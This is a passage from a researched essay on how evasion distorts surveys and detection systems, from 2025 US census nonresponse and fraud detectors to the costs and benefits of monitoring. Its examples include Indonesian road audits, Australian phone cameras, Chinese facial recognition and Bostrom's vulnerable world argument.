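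In general, if the counts find *a* and *b* people, with *m* people in both, the estimated population is *ab* / *m*. Here the two counts together found 950 different people, which leaves an estimated 50 in neither. This works only if being in one count doesn't change a person's chance of being in the other.

Now suppose another 200 residents hide from both counts. They are not in the 900, the 500 or the 450, so the estimate is still 1,000, although 1,200 people live there. The officials could not detect the error from these figures. A young man who hid from Britain's 1991 census because of the poll tax would have had the same reason to hide from a follow-up survey.

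Matching errors raise the estimate, which can offset the underestimate caused by hiding. If people give different spellings or false names and officials fail to match 45 of the 450, the overlap drops to 405 and the estimate rises to 1,111. A figure that looks about right may therefore contain both errors. A third source would help only if it included some of the hidden people, which hospital records might but another official at the door probably wouldn't.

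Estimating undetected fraud in the same way, from the overlap in the fraud that two detection programs catch, can give too low a figure. If both programs learned from the same past cases, they will tend to catch and miss the same people. The large overlap would then make it look as if very little fraud had escaped.

### Nonresponse bias

Nonresponse bias is the error that arises when people who don't answer a survey differ from those who do. It equals *m* × (*R* − *N*), where *m* is the share of people who don't answer, *R* is the result among those who answer and *N* is what the result would have been among those who don't. A survey with many refusals can therefore still be accurate if the people who refuse are like everyone else, but even a few refusals can make a survey badly wrong about a small group if most of them come from that group.

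The Current Population Survey shows how a modest difference between people who answer and people who don't can distort a survey's results. The Census Bureau interviews about 60,000 American households for it each month, and the official unemployment rate comes from the answers. Between January and November 2025, non-citizen immigrants fell from 7.3 to 6.6 per cent of the survey's respondents aged 16 and over. Suppose, for illustration, that a third of people don't answer, and that 8.9 per cent of them are non-citizen immigrants. The error in the survey's figure is then one-third of (6.6 − 8.9), or about −0.8 percentage points. That would explain the whole fall even if nobody had left the country.

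Those percentages come from respondent counts in the St. Louis Fed's *What Is Affecting the CPS Data on Shifts in Immigrant and Native-Born* (2025). The number of non-naturalised immigrants who responded fell by 16.6 per cent, while the number of native-born respondents fell by 6.2 per cent. The larger fall doesn't by itself prove that immigrants were refusing to respond, since some may have left the country.

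### How the survey found 3.8 million extra Americans

The CPS produces national estimates by giving each respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent represents. The weights have to add up to totals that the Census Bureau projects in advance for each combination of age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. Washington Monthly (2025) could therefore report on 1 September that the October survey would show exactly 5,308,938 Hispanic men aged 25 to 34. There is no fixed total for immigrants, so their estimated number depends on who answers and what they say about their birthplace.

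Apricitas' *America is Flying Blind on Immigration* explains the effect with an imaginary town. In this example, which changes the original numbers, the town has 1,000 residents, including 200 Hispanic immigrants and 200 Hispanic natives. A survey of 100 people would normally reach 20 from each group. If half of the immigrants stop answering, it reaches 10 immigrants and 20 natives. The answers are still weighted to represent 400 Hispanic residents, so the survey reports 133 immigrants and 267 natives. Nobody has moved, but the town appears to have lost 67 immigrants and gained 67 natives.

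Something similar happened nationally. The table compares the changes the CPS reported with those from a simpler calculation, which multiplies each group's share of respondents by the survey's total adult population (272.7 million in January and 274.6 million in November).

| Group | Respondents in January 2025 | Change by November | Population change, simple calculation | Population change, CPS |
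|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native-born | 68,069 | −6.2% | +3.4 million | +3.80 million |
| Naturalised immigrants | 6,142 | −5.6% | +0.4 million | +0.36 million |
| Non-naturalised immigrants | 5,867 | −16.6% | −2.0 million | −2.22 million |

The simple calculation ignores age, sex and ethnicity but still comes close to the published changes. The estimated number of native-born people rose by 3.8 million between January and November, even though fewer of them answered, because responses from non-naturalised immigrants fell much further and the total was fixed. The estimated number of immigrants, naturalised and non-naturalised together, fell by 1.86 million.

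The rise in the native-born population can't be right. It was 2.6 times the average annual increase between 2014 and 2019, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) had forecast a rise of about 1 million. Births and deaths are well recorded, and a native-born adult who appears in the 2025 data must have been born by 2009 or have come back from abroad.

The error also affected claims about jobs. Apricitas quotes a White House boast that more than 2.5 million native-born Americans had gained employment in a year. The share of native-born Americans with a job hadn't risen, but the error had inflated the survey's count of native-born Americans. It had much less effect on percentages such as the native-born unemployment rate.

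### Checking the fall against payrolls

The St. Louis Fed's economists used a separate survey of about 121,000 businesses and public agencies. Employers count everyone on their payroll, including people who wouldn't open the door to an official. The economists worked out how many of the new jobs native-born workers would normally have filled, and attributed the rest to immigrants.

| Step, January to November 2025 | Published job figures | Lower estimate from Federal Reserve staff |
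|---|---|---|
| Jobs added, according to employers | 499,000 | 187,000 |
| The same in household-survey terms (2.6% more) | 512,000 | 192,000 |
| Jobs for 1 million more native-born adults, 59% of whom work | 590,000 | 590,000 |
| Jobs left for immigrants | −78,000 | −398,000 |
| Change in immigrant population, 63.5% of whom work | −123,000 | −627,000 |

If this range is right, people leaving the country account for 7 to 34 per cent of the 1.86 million fall. Most of the rest would be people who still lived in the United States but had stopped answering.

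The range is less precise than it looks. The calculation assumes that the native-born employment rate stayed at 59 per cent. There are more than 220 million native-born adults, so if their employment rate had risen by only a tenth of a percentage point, they would have taken about 220,000 more jobs, and the estimated loss of immigrants would grow by about 350,000. But the estimate would reach the full 1.86 million only if the native-born rate had risen by a third to a half of a percentage point. According to Apricitas, the rate among working-age native-born Americans had fallen slightly since 2024.

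Payrolls also miss people who work for cash. The Center for Immigration Studies estimates that a third of the immigrant workers who disappeared from the CPS had been paid off the books. Allowing for that would raise the St. Louis Fed's range to roughly 185,000 to 940,000, still at most about half of what the survey reported.

### The case that the decline was real

Camarota and Zeigler (2025) made the Center's best case in *Why the Decline in the Foreign-Born in the Monthly Household Survey*, which covers the survey's drop of 2.2 million immigrants of all ages in the first eight months of 2025. They accepted that fear of enforcement could make immigrants avoid the survey, and looked for signs that such avoidance should leave.

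If immigrants were refusing, they argued, the overall response rate should have dropped suddenly, but in 2025 it stayed close to its long-running downward trend. In August the rate jumped and the number of immigrants hardly changed, which is hard to explain if refusals caused the whole decline in that number. The overall rate is a weak test, though, because, as the economist Jed Kolko told CBS News, immigrants are a small minority and many could stop answering with little effect on the total. If non-naturalised immigrants had dropped out only as fast as the native-born, the November survey would have had about 610 more respondents, less than 1 per cent of the January sample. In a note, Camarota and Zeigler say that by July the response rate was 0.6 per cent below its trend, a shortfall of about the size that selective refusal would produce.

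They also found no increase in missing answers to the questions about birthplace and citizenship, which is good evidence that people who took part weren't skipping them. But this measure can't detect households that refused the whole survey, or people who falsely said they were born in the United States.

Households stay in the CPS for four months, leave for eight and return for four more, so new and returning households can be compared. If immigrants had left the country, their numbers should have fallen in both groups. If the survey had frightened them, the fall should have been larger among new households. The St. Louis Fed found a much larger fall among new households, and found that returning non-naturalised immigrants behaved more like everyone else. Camarota and Zeigler had found no obvious problem among households in their first month, whereas the St. Louis Fed grouped the first four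 months together. They had also looked only as far as August and included naturalised citizens. The St. Louis Fed's comparison seems more informative because it leaves out naturalised citizens, who have less to fear, but the disagreement means this test doesn't settle whether immigrants left the country or avoided the survey.

The Center's argument about weights starts from the 2025 totals, which assumed that immigration would stay high. The survey therefore had to show more Hispanic and Asian people every month. Many of them are immigrants, so the immigrant count should have risen, yet it fell. But as the imaginary town shows, if immigrants stop responding, the survey can still reach a growing Hispanic total by giving more weight to native-born Hispanic respondents.

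Camarota and Zeigler also point out that the same survey had recorded a rise of 8.3 million immigrants in the previous four years, so it could evidently detect large changes. Part of that rise came from a change in the survey's weights in January 2025. The new weights would have added 2.87 million adults to the population estimate for December 2024.

Their economic evidence is more persuasive. Monthly job growth fell from an average of 171,000 in late 2024 to 27,000 between May and August 2025, and more people were leaving jobs in construction, hotels and restaurants, which employ many immigrants. A weak economy could also slow hiring. But even Kolko, who thinks the survey greatly exaggerates the decline, saw signs in these industries that the unauthorised population had begun to shrink. Both sides therefore accept that some people left, but disagree about how many.

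### Why immigrants might avoid a confidential survey

By law, the Census Bureau can't give anyone's survey answers to immigration authorities. But in a 2018 Bureau survey, 28 per cent of people were very or extremely concerned that it wouldn't keep their census answers confidential, according to NPR's *How DOGE's push to amass data could hurt the reliability*. In 2025, interviewers told NPR that people who turned them away had mentioned DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, which had sought access to personal records across the government. A White House spokesman called it "a hard stretch" to infer widespread distrust from a small group of refusals.

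A few interviewers' experiences can't show how common such refusals were. Business Standard notes that the fall in immigrant responses coincided with the push to use tax and health insurance records for immigration enforcement, but arrests were rising at the same time. If the data sharing did contribute, the Census Bureau lost respondents because of what other agencies did. Nancy Bates, a former senior researcher at the Bureau, told NPR that the public isn't good at telling federal agencies apart.

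### The 2026 revisions

The survey's count of immigrants began to recover at the end of 2025. FRED's *Population Level* (2026), an official series covering people aged 16 and over, shows a rise of 347,000 in December and another 830,000 in January. These gains reversed almost two-thirds of the earlier drop of 1.86 million. Migration can't explain such a jump, because the Census Bureau projected net migration of only about 321,000 for the whole year to June 2026.

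Employment figures also swung. The National Foundation for American Policy's *Labor Force Analysis* (2026) reports that native-born employment fell by 1.2 million between December and January, while immigrant employment rose by 600,000. An official who had credited government policy with the earlier gains for native-born workers would have had to explain a sudden loss.

Camarota (2026), in *What to Make of Foreign-Born Numbers in the January 2026 Employment Data?*, pointed out that the January survey still used the old population totals, which assumed net migration of 2.79 million a year. The new totals arrived in March. Kolko, in *Four takeaways from the new Census population estimates*, had calculated that they would remove 724,000 people from the survey's population. Using the new totals, Camarota (2026), in *Immigrant Population Down, but Maybe Less than We Thought*, reported that the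 immigrant population was 1.1 million smaller in February 2026 than in January 2025. He acknowledged that this decline was smaller than the 2025 data had suggested but still considered it substantial.

Even the 1.1 million figure compares two months with different weights. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, the new totals reduced the estimated labour force by 1.4 million and raised the estimated number of people outside it by 1.2 million. These changes don't reflect people losing or leaving jobs.

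Other estimates put the change in 2025 closer to zero. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in January 2026 the CBO estimated the country had gained about 410,000 immigrants in 2025. In *Measuring the 2020s Immigration Surge and Decline*, Edelberg, Foote and colleagues (2026) used visas, border crossings, deportations and likely departures to estimate a range from a loss of 525,000 to a gain of 115,000.

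| Source | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Camarota and Zeigler, all ages | January to August 2025 | −2.2 million |
| CPS as first published, aged 16 and over | January to November 2025 | −1.86 million |
| Camarota, with new totals, aged 16 and over | January 2025 to February 2026 | −1.1 million |
| St. Louis Fed, aged 16 and over | January to November 2025 | −627,000 to −123,000 |
| Edelberg and colleagues, net migration | 2025 | −525,000 to +115,000 |
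| CBO, net migration | 2025 | +410,000 |
| U.S. Census Bureau, net migration | July 2024 to June 2025 | +1.3 million |
| U.S. Census Bureau, projected net migration | July 2025 to June 2026 | +321,000 |

Some of these figures conflict less than they seem to. The Census Bureau's 1.3 million includes the last six months of 2024, before the change of government. Net migration also leaves out deaths, and births don't offset them because immigrants' children born in the United States don't count as immigrants. The immigrant population can therefore shrink in a year when slightly more people arrive than leave.

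The official estimates also have weaknesses. The CBO uses CPS responses as one of its inputs, so its figure isn't fully independent of the survey. Camarota suspects that the Census Bureau underestimates how many unauthorised immigrants have left, which is the hardest part to measure. The Bureau acknowledges the difficulty, and for its 2026 projection it assumed that emigration would double.

The evidence suggests that immigration nearly stopped adding to the population in 2025, and the number of immigrants may have fallen by a few hundred thousand. A fall of nearly 2 million is hard to reconcile with the payroll figures or the survey's own rebound.

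The argument continued through 2026. In September, Welborn's *Measurable and Stunning 18-Month Decline in Number of Foreign Born* (2026) put the fall at 2.9 million over eighteen months. In October, Bier's *US Immigrant Share Growing at the Slowest Pace Since the 1960s* (2026) described slow growth in immigrants' share of the population. In November, Rykowski wrote in *Census Bureau* (2026) that the number of immigrants had stagnated or declined in 2025–26. All three have strong views on immigration policy.

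The Census Bureau's larger American Community Survey put the immigrant population at 50.4 million in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. The CPS had shown 53.3 million in January of that year and 51.9 million in June. The June figure is 1.5 million above the American Community Survey's, a gap about as large as the disputed 1.4 million drop in the CPS.

### The television question

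People who want to influence a record can also give false answers. Many governments decide who is poor enough for help by asking what households own, because incomes are hard to check. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and their co-authors worked with Indonesia's government to test whether people change their answers when they see what the government asks about. In randomly chosen provinces, the census used to select households for aid included a question about flat-screen televisions.

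In a separate survey about six months later, people in those provinces underreported owning such a television by 16 per cent. If 200 households in a town owned one and would normally have said so, only about 168 would report it. Björkegren and colleagues cite the 16 per cent figure as an example of people manipulating a decision rule.

The study also checked television sales, an independent source. Sales didn't fall, which suggests that people were hiding televisions from the interviewer rather than going without them. The underreporting faded in later surveys. This is fairly reassuring for a government worried that its poverty test might stop people buying useful things, but it's a warning for anyone who relies on the survey answers.

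The separate survey had no power to grant or refuse aid, although people may have thought it did. One agency's question had made another set of data less accurate. Data sharing by tax and health officials may have reduced responses to the CPS in a similar way. Adding more questions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Björkegren and colleagues cite research by Paul Niehaus and co-authors showing that, where officials are corrupt, using more poverty indicators can make aid less well targeted because eligibility becomes harder to verify.

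### What evasion does to an AI system's training data

A fraud detector usually learns what offenders look like from past cases that investigators have confirmed, so its examples of fraud leave out offenders who escaped. If the operator labels everyone it hasn't caught as honest, those offenders become examples of honesty, and the detector learns to treat whatever they did to escape as a sign of innocence.

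Suppose a benefit agency has 1,000 fraudulent claimants. The careless ones submit documents that contradict each other, and the careful ones make sure theirs match. After the first year, the agency retrains its detector on the people it caught, and some careless claimants learn to be careful.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless fraudsters | 600 | 300 |
| Careful fraudsters | 400 | 700 |
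| Careless fraudsters caught | 480 (80%) | 270 (90%) |
| Careful fraudsters caught | 40 (10%) | 35 (5%) |
| Share of all fraudsters caught | 52% | 31% |
| Detector's score on a test set of known cases | 75% | 80% |

The last row assumes that the agency tests its detector on confirmed cases with the same mix of careless people and fraudsters as it caught that year. About nine in ten of those caught are careless, so the detector's score rises as it gets better at spotting carelessness, even as the share of fraudsters it catches falls from about half to less than a third. A manager could truthfully report higher measured accuracy, fewer detected frauds and lower investigation costs, and conclude that fraud was disappearing.

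Random audits can break this loop. Suppose the agency has 100,000 claimants, checks 5,000 of them at random in the second year and recognises every fraud it checks. It should find about 50 fraudsters, 35 of them careful. The detector caught the same number of careful fraudsters in the whole year, but the audits find them in their true proportion to other fraudsters. The agency could use some of these cases to retrain the detector and keep the rest to test it. In practice inspectors miss some careful frauds too, so even this test would somewhat overstate how well the detector works.

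Björkegren and colleagues show in theoretical work that manipulation can sometimes improve predictions, if the people who find it easiest to change their data are also the ones the operator is looking for. For example, a lender that wants organised borrowers might identify some of them by who makes the effort to meet its published criteria. But an operator has to test whether this holds, because organised fraudsters could make the same effort.

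### When people conceal what they think

The economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. Someone who dislikes the government may praise it in public because everyone else seems to support it, and that praise makes the next person more cautious. Kuran argued that this is why the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone. When a few people spoke openly, others discovered how many agreed with them.

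If a government trains software on what people write in public, the software will learn from these false statements. Repression also leads people to write less of what they really think, so the software has fewer examples of dissent to learn from. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang used an experiment with AI and data on censorship in China, and found that the more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI identified posts to censor.

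Accuracy fell further during crises, when people began to say what they thought. The software may therefore do well for years on cautious everyday posts and fail when its operator needs it most. Yang also found that collecting more data of the same kind didn't easily solve the problem, because people had censored those posts too. Data from countries where people can speak freely did help the censor, so large language models, which learn from text from around the world, may suffer less from this problem than software trained only on domestic posts.

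Many people will be glad that censorship software fails in this way, but systems with aims that most people support can fail the same way. If employees know that their company scores their messages to detect unhappiness or safety concerns, they will probably write more cheerfully. The company may then retrain its software on messages in which even worried employees sound content.

### Warning signs

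None of these signs proves evasion, but each is a reason to order a random audit or find an independent source.

- A total changes faster than people could, such as 830,000 more immigrants in one month.
- A fall in one group comes with an impossible rise in another, such as 3.8 million extra native-born adults.
- Responses fall more among people who are new to a survey than among those who already know it.
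- Two sources that used to agree, such as household surveys and payrolls, begin to diverge.
- Reported ownership or income falls while sales figures or bank records stay the same.
- A detector's accuracy improves on known cases, but random checks find as much offending as before.
- An operator's only evidence that evasion has fallen is that it is catching fewer people.

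## Deciding how much to monitor

Random audits and independent sources can show an overseer how much evasion there is, but not whether more monitoring is the right response. Sometimes it is, and some of the clearest evidence comes from gravel road projects in Indonesia, where the monitors were human auditors.

### Indonesia: auditing every road

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) describes an experiment in 608 villages on Java that were about to surface a dirt road with government money in 2003 and 2004. Each village normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a visit from the national auditors. Randomly chosen villages learned, before building began, that the auditors would definitely come.

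To measure theft separately from the audits, engineers dug samples out of each finished road and estimated how much rock, sand and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked local suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. In villages with the usual low chance of an audit, the team couldn't account for 27.7 per cent of the reported spending. A guaranteed audit cut that by about eight percentage points, or roughly $700 on a typical grant of $8,800, not counting the cost of the auditors. Villages audited only after the road was finished improved as much as those also audited during the work, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than any correction on site.

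Even when an audit was certain, about 20 per cent of the money went missing. Being audited did not guarantee a penalty. The auditors found problems in 90 per cent of villages, but these were mostly poor paperwork, which would rarely be enough to convict anyone. They did read their findings aloud at a public meeting, which village heads facing an election within two years had the most reason to fear. Olken's estimates suggest that only about 6 per cent went missing in those villages.

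The auditors didn't check who got the paid jobs, and in audited villages the project head's relatives were about 14 percentage points more likely to have one. Olken thinks officials probably gave relatives jobs as a substitute for stealing, though he can't rule out that they did it because they expected relatives to work harder.

He also tested a gentler alternative, sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money. The invitations raised attendance by about 40 per cent but had no measurable effect on the total that went missing.

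### Australia: cameras that look for phones

Several Australian states use AI cameras to detect drivers holding phones. In Queensland, the cameras photograph the number plate and front seats of every passing vehicle, and software checks for a phone or an unworn seatbelt. If it finds neither, it deletes the images. Otherwise, an officer decides whether there was an offence, according to the Queensland Government's *Mobile phone and seatbelt cameras*.

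New South Wales began using such cameras in 2019, aiming to check each registered vehicle at least 20 times a year on average, according to the Narrandera Argus' *Traffic infringements now under greater watch*. The state's transport secretary, Josh Murray, told Shepparton News that the cameras caught as many as one driver in 400 using a phone at first, and one in 1,200 in 2025. Meeting the target with today's 7.5 million vehicles would take 150 million checks a year, which even at the 2025 rate would find about 125,000 offences.

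When South Australia's cameras began working in June 2024, they detected about 1,300 drivers a day using mobile phones. Police only sent warning letters for the first three months, and the Premier of South Australia's *Mobile phone use by drivers down with new cameras* reports that detections fell by 74 per cent in that time, to about 350 a day. After six months of fines, the total fall was 86 per cent.

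The letters may have had less effect than that suggests. South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection cameras making their mark* (2024) reports offence rates of 0.42 per cent of vehicles in the last 30 days of warnings and 0.23 per cent in the first month of fines. If traffic was similar in both months, 0.42 per cent is about 630 drivers a day. Either many drivers stopped just before the fines began, or the figure of 350 is actually from the first weeks of fines.

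Both states' figures come only from places with cameras. South Australia had five sites, all in the city, and a driver who knows where they are can put the phone down for a few seconds. In New South Wales the cameras have mostly been hidden, and many can be moved, so the fall there is better evidence of a change in habits. But focus groups in *Is There Value in Show and Tell?* (Truelove, Stefanidis and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2023) suggested that some drivers might hold their phones lower instead of giving them up. Drivers thought visible cameras were fairer and hidden ones deterred more, and in a survey of 1,168 people a mixture of the two came out best. Murray says the programme has saved lives, which is plausible, but showing it would take crash records rather than offence rates.

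Once a camera is in place, it is easy to use it for another offence. In July 2024, New South Wales began fining people for seatbelt offences caught by its phone-detection cameras. Seatbelt fines rose from around 28,000 in the first seven months of that year to almost 70,000 in the same months of 2025, according to the NRMA's *Most common offences caught on camera NSW*. Fines rose because the state had started looking for the offence, not because drivers had become more careless. In 88 per cent of cases, the person was wearing a belt, but incorrectly.

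### China: facial recognition and protest

Monitoring can also stop people from doing things they should be free to do. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared Chinese police forces' purchases of facial recognition with data from news reports on local protests, demands and threats.

Police bought more of the technology after unrest, so a simple comparison would make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. The researchers therefore identified the weather conditions that usually made unrest more likely, and found that those conditions had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. A stock one standard deviation larger, roughly a typical difference between places, cut the effect by about a quarter. The same increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone didn't reduce unrest, and neither did AI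 that other local agencies had bought.

Unlike the weather, the purchases were chosen, so some other difference between these places could explain part of the result. News data from a censored country will also miss some protests. The study can't show whether police removed organisers or frightened everyone else into staying at home.

The system worked by the standards of the police, which is why anyone who believes in a right to protest would object to it. A monitoring system is effective if it reduces the conduct it targets, and legitimate if the people under it have good reason to accept its purpose, its rules and the authority of whoever runs it. Better results can't make up for a lack of legitimacy. Java's audits have a stronger claim to legitimacy because they protected villagers' money and the findings went to the villagers, who could vote the village head out.

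### When watching people makes their work worse

Closer monitoring may not help, even when its aim is legitimate. In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) studied a 14,000-person plant in southern China, then the second largest mobile phone factory in the world. Managers could see across floors as long as football fields and tell a worker's job from the colour of their hat.

Three Chinese-born students took jobs on the production lines, and only three senior managers knew they were researchers. The students found that workers used codes and other tricks to hide what they were doing. Some of what the workers hid was useful, such as small experiments with better ways to do the job. Bernstein then ran a five-month field experiment that shielded some lines from view. Even a modest increase in a group's privacy produced a significant and lasting improvement in the line's performance.

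The factory also tracked every line's output and quality, so one lesson might be to monitor results and let people choose how to achieve them. That suits phones, which are easy to count and test, much better than a nuclear plant, where a dangerous shortcut may have no visible result for years. Bernstein's workers were also hiding from human observers. Software that records every hand movement would make hiding harder, which might expose slacking but could also end the useful experiments.

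### Whether people mind AI more than human monitors

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, asked students to think up ideas for a theme park over Zoom. Some believed an AI was monitoring them, and others believed a research assistant was. After three minutes, both groups heard that they weren't producing enough ideas. Each student then worked alone for five minutes.

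| | AI monitor | Human monitor |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, share who criticised the monitoring | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| First experiment, ideas per person | 6.1 | 8.4 |
| Second experiment, share who criticised the monitoring | 11.7% | 0% |
| Second experiment, ideas per person | 6.2 | 7.7 |

The "AI" was only a Zoom account the researchers had created, so the difference came from what the students believed. In the first experiment, the assistant also spoke to the students, while the AI sent text. The second experiment removed that difference, and the gap in ideas shrank but remained. Neither experiment had an unmonitored group, so the results don't show that monitoring itself made people less productive.

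In another experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to quit. When the monitoring was meant to evaluate them, the average was 5.20 for AI and 4.92 for a human, a difference that could be due to chance. When it was meant to give them feedback, the averages were 4.34 for AI and 4.55 for a human. Changing the purpose of AI monitoring therefore made about three times as much difference as the choice between AI and a human. Real employees would soon notice if their manager called the monitoring "feedback" but used it to decide whom to sack.

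These results may be partly out of date, because Schlund and Zitek registered three of their four experiments between May 2021 and November 2022, before most people had used a capable chatbot. They argue that people resent AI monitors because they expect software to miss the context of what they do. That expectation may have weakened since. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025), which reports three experiments on when people hand decisions to algorithms, notes that other researchers now dispute that people are generally reluctant to do so. But van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025), in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers’ compliance*, still see being judged out of context as a key reason why online workers comply with, alter or resist algorithmic monitoring.

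In 2022, cameras issued 312,945 fines for phone use while driving in Australia, and police officers issued 49,397. Truelove, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Camera or cop*, asked 292 drivers to compare the two. The drivers rated officers as fairer, especially for listening, respect and politeness, although the differences were small to moderate. Truelove and colleagues also cite a Queensland trial in which the authorities used principles of fair treatment to rewrite the letter sent with speeding fines. Drivers over 25 who received the new letter were 11 per cent less likely to speed again within a year. Some of the resentment of automated enforcement may therefore come from how the operator treats people afterwards.

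More accurate AI won't necessarily bother people less. In one study in *Feeling watched* (Zhang, 2026), people looked at the profiles Google had built of them, and the more accurate the profile, the more watched they felt. Those who felt more watched were more willing to change their advertising settings. They were also more likely to think that protecting their privacy was futile, although a later study in the same thesis didn't find this effect. *Feeling watched* also describes how people justify continuing to use services that make them feel watched, so an operator shouldn't take continued use as a sign that people accept its monitoring.

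### Wikipedia after the Snowden disclosures

People who keep using a service may use it less. In June 2013, Edward Snowden's leaked documents revealed PRISM, an American online surveillance programme. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney examined what happened to traffic on 48 Wikipedia articles about subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, which he chose using the Department of Homeland Security's list of terrorism-related terms.

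He fitted one trend line to the monthly views before the disclosures and another to those after. Between the end of the first line and the start of the second, views dropped by more than 30 per cent, according to *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-produced newspaper. Reading about dirty bombs is legal, so if fear caused the drop, it was a chilling effect. An earlier study of Google searches had found a fall of only 5 per cent for sensitive terms.

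The Signpost's reviewer praised Penney's care but pointed out that he counted only desktop views, at a time when readers were moving to phones. That shift would explain a gradual decline better than a sudden one, and Penney ran the same analysis on all of Wikipedia to check for a general trend. The Boston Marathon bombing that April is another possible cause. It probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and their interest would have faded by the summer anyway. The 5 per cent from Google is the more cautious figure for planning.

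The change that June was in people's knowledge of the surveillance. An operator that tests a monitoring system in secret will therefore learn nothing about its chilling effect, which may begin only when the public finds out.

### Bostrom's case for watching nearly everyone

A driver whose phone use goes undetected usually gets home safely. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what we should do if missing a single case could kill millions of people.

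Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one may be black, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. It was luck that nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large facilities, because nobody knew this before the physics was done. If people could have made them at home from ordinary materials, it's hard to see how cities would have survived. Among billions of people, a few will always be willing to use such a weapon, and advances in biotechnology might one day give them something comparable.

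Punishment can't deter an attacker who expects to die, so the state would have to step in before the attack. Since it can't know who will attack, it might have to watch everyone. Bostrom imagines each person wearing a device with cameras and microphones, software that screens the recordings, and officers who check what it flags. He discusses how a tyrant could abuse this system, and he doesn't recommend building it now. He argues that if the technology for such attacks arrives, and nobody can stop it spreading or defend against it, a society must be able to prevent nearly every attack to survive.

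"Nearly every" is a demanding standard. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one person in 100 million attempts such an attack each year. In a population of 8 billion, that would be 80 attempts a year.

| Share of attempts stopped | Chance of at least one success in a year | Chance in a century |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 55% | almost certain |
| 99.99% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 99.9999% | 0.008% | 0.8% |

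A monitor that stopped 99 per cent of attempts would be excellent for almost any other offence, but here it would probably let an attack through within two years. The stakes also change how false positives should be weighed. If the system wrongly flagged one person in a million each year, it would flag 8,000 innocent people and 80 attackers. Someone convinced of the danger could reasonably say that 8,000 short interviews are a trivial burden by comparison.

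### The case for imperfect enforcement

Others think that gaps in enforcement are worth keeping, even though some guilty people slip through them.

One reason is that people need room to discover that a law is wrong. Sex between men was a crime in England and Wales until 1967. The cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike argued in 2013 that the public could hardly have come to support same-sex marriage or legal cannabis if perfect enforcement had kept everyone from same-sex relationships and cannabis. But President Ulysses Grant said in his 1869 inaugural address that strict enforcement is the most effective way to get a bad law repealed. He may be right about laws that annoy most voters, such as a badly chosen speed limit, but if a law burdens a small and unpopular group, the majority can put up with its strict enforcement for a very long time.

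Gaps in monitoring also limit the damage from mistakes. Suppose a tax rule wrongly treats 5 per cent of 10,000 shops as owing money. Inspectors who visit a tenth of the shops will wrong about 50 owners, and somebody may appeal before they reach the rest. Software that checks every shop can wrong 500 overnight, though it can also correct all 500 cases just as quickly once someone finds the fault. Partial enforcement can also be unfair, because somebody has to choose whom to check. Truelove and colleagues cite young Australian drivers who believed that police treated them differently because of their provisional plates, their sex or their cars. Choosing people by lottery would still limit the damage without giving officers that discretion.

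The third reason is political. A government that can see every meeting can monitor its opponents, and even a trustworthy government will eventually hand the system to its successor. Repression has usually needed many officers, and it is held in check when some of them refuse orders or talk to journalists. That check may already be weakening, since Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition.

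A supporter of Bostrom's argument can answer that people recover from tyranny but not from extinction. People have recovered from past tyrannies, but they might not recover from one that could detect every attempt to organise against it, so both sides fear something permanent. Which fear should weigh more depends on how likely a black ball is, whether narrower controls could contain it, and how likely a near-total monitoring system is to end up controlled by people who would abuse it. Nobody can yet estimate any of these well.

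### What evasion does to both arguments

Evasion weakens Bostrom's remedy because some people are more likely to evade monitoring than others. South Australian drivers responded strongly to phone cameras, but police were still warning repeat offenders six months after fines began, according to South Australia Police's *Mobile phone detection camera fines six-month update* (2025). Someone planning mass murder has even less to lose than those repeat offenders and far more reason to prepare. A system could therefore stop 99.99 per cent of ordinary crime but a much smaller share of the attacks it was built to prevent.

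A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can scan conversations for signs that someone is planning serious harm. But people can download some models and run them on their own machines, where no company sees what they ask. Those with the worst intentions have the most reason to do this. The people who keep using the company's service include students, novelists and anxious parents, and some of them will stop asking lawful questions if they think a machine may report them. So a drop in alarming conversations wouldn't show that the danger had fallen.

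Monitoring these services can still be worthwhile. Some dangerous people are careless or impulsive, and an attacker who moves to a downloadable model loses capability if those models are weaker. If downloadable models take a year to catch up in some dangerous skill, monitoring can delay attackers by a year, which is valuable as long as somebody uses that time to prepare defences.

To close the gap completely, a government would have to monitor private computers too, and then whatever people used instead. Each remaining gap could be used to justify more monitoring. Before expanding it, an overseer should ask whether narrower controls, which involve watching far fewer people, would remove most of the risk. For example, an overseer could monitor the few sellers of particular materials or equipment that an attacker may still need, and a developer can test a model for dangerous skills before releasing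 it for download.

Even if enforcement should stay imperfect, evasion is a poor way to keep it so, because it favors people with money, skill or nerve, who aren't necessarily the people with a good case against the law. Ecuador's companies could invent costs, while a Danish employee could hardly hide her wages. Secret evasion also doesn't test a law, because nobody hears about it. The Transvaal's Indians won their negotiations by refusing openly. And operators tend to respond to evasion with more monitoring. Legislators who want gaps in enforcement would do better to write them into the law, for example by capping the share of people an agency may check or by putting some records off limits.

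### A procedure for choosing the level

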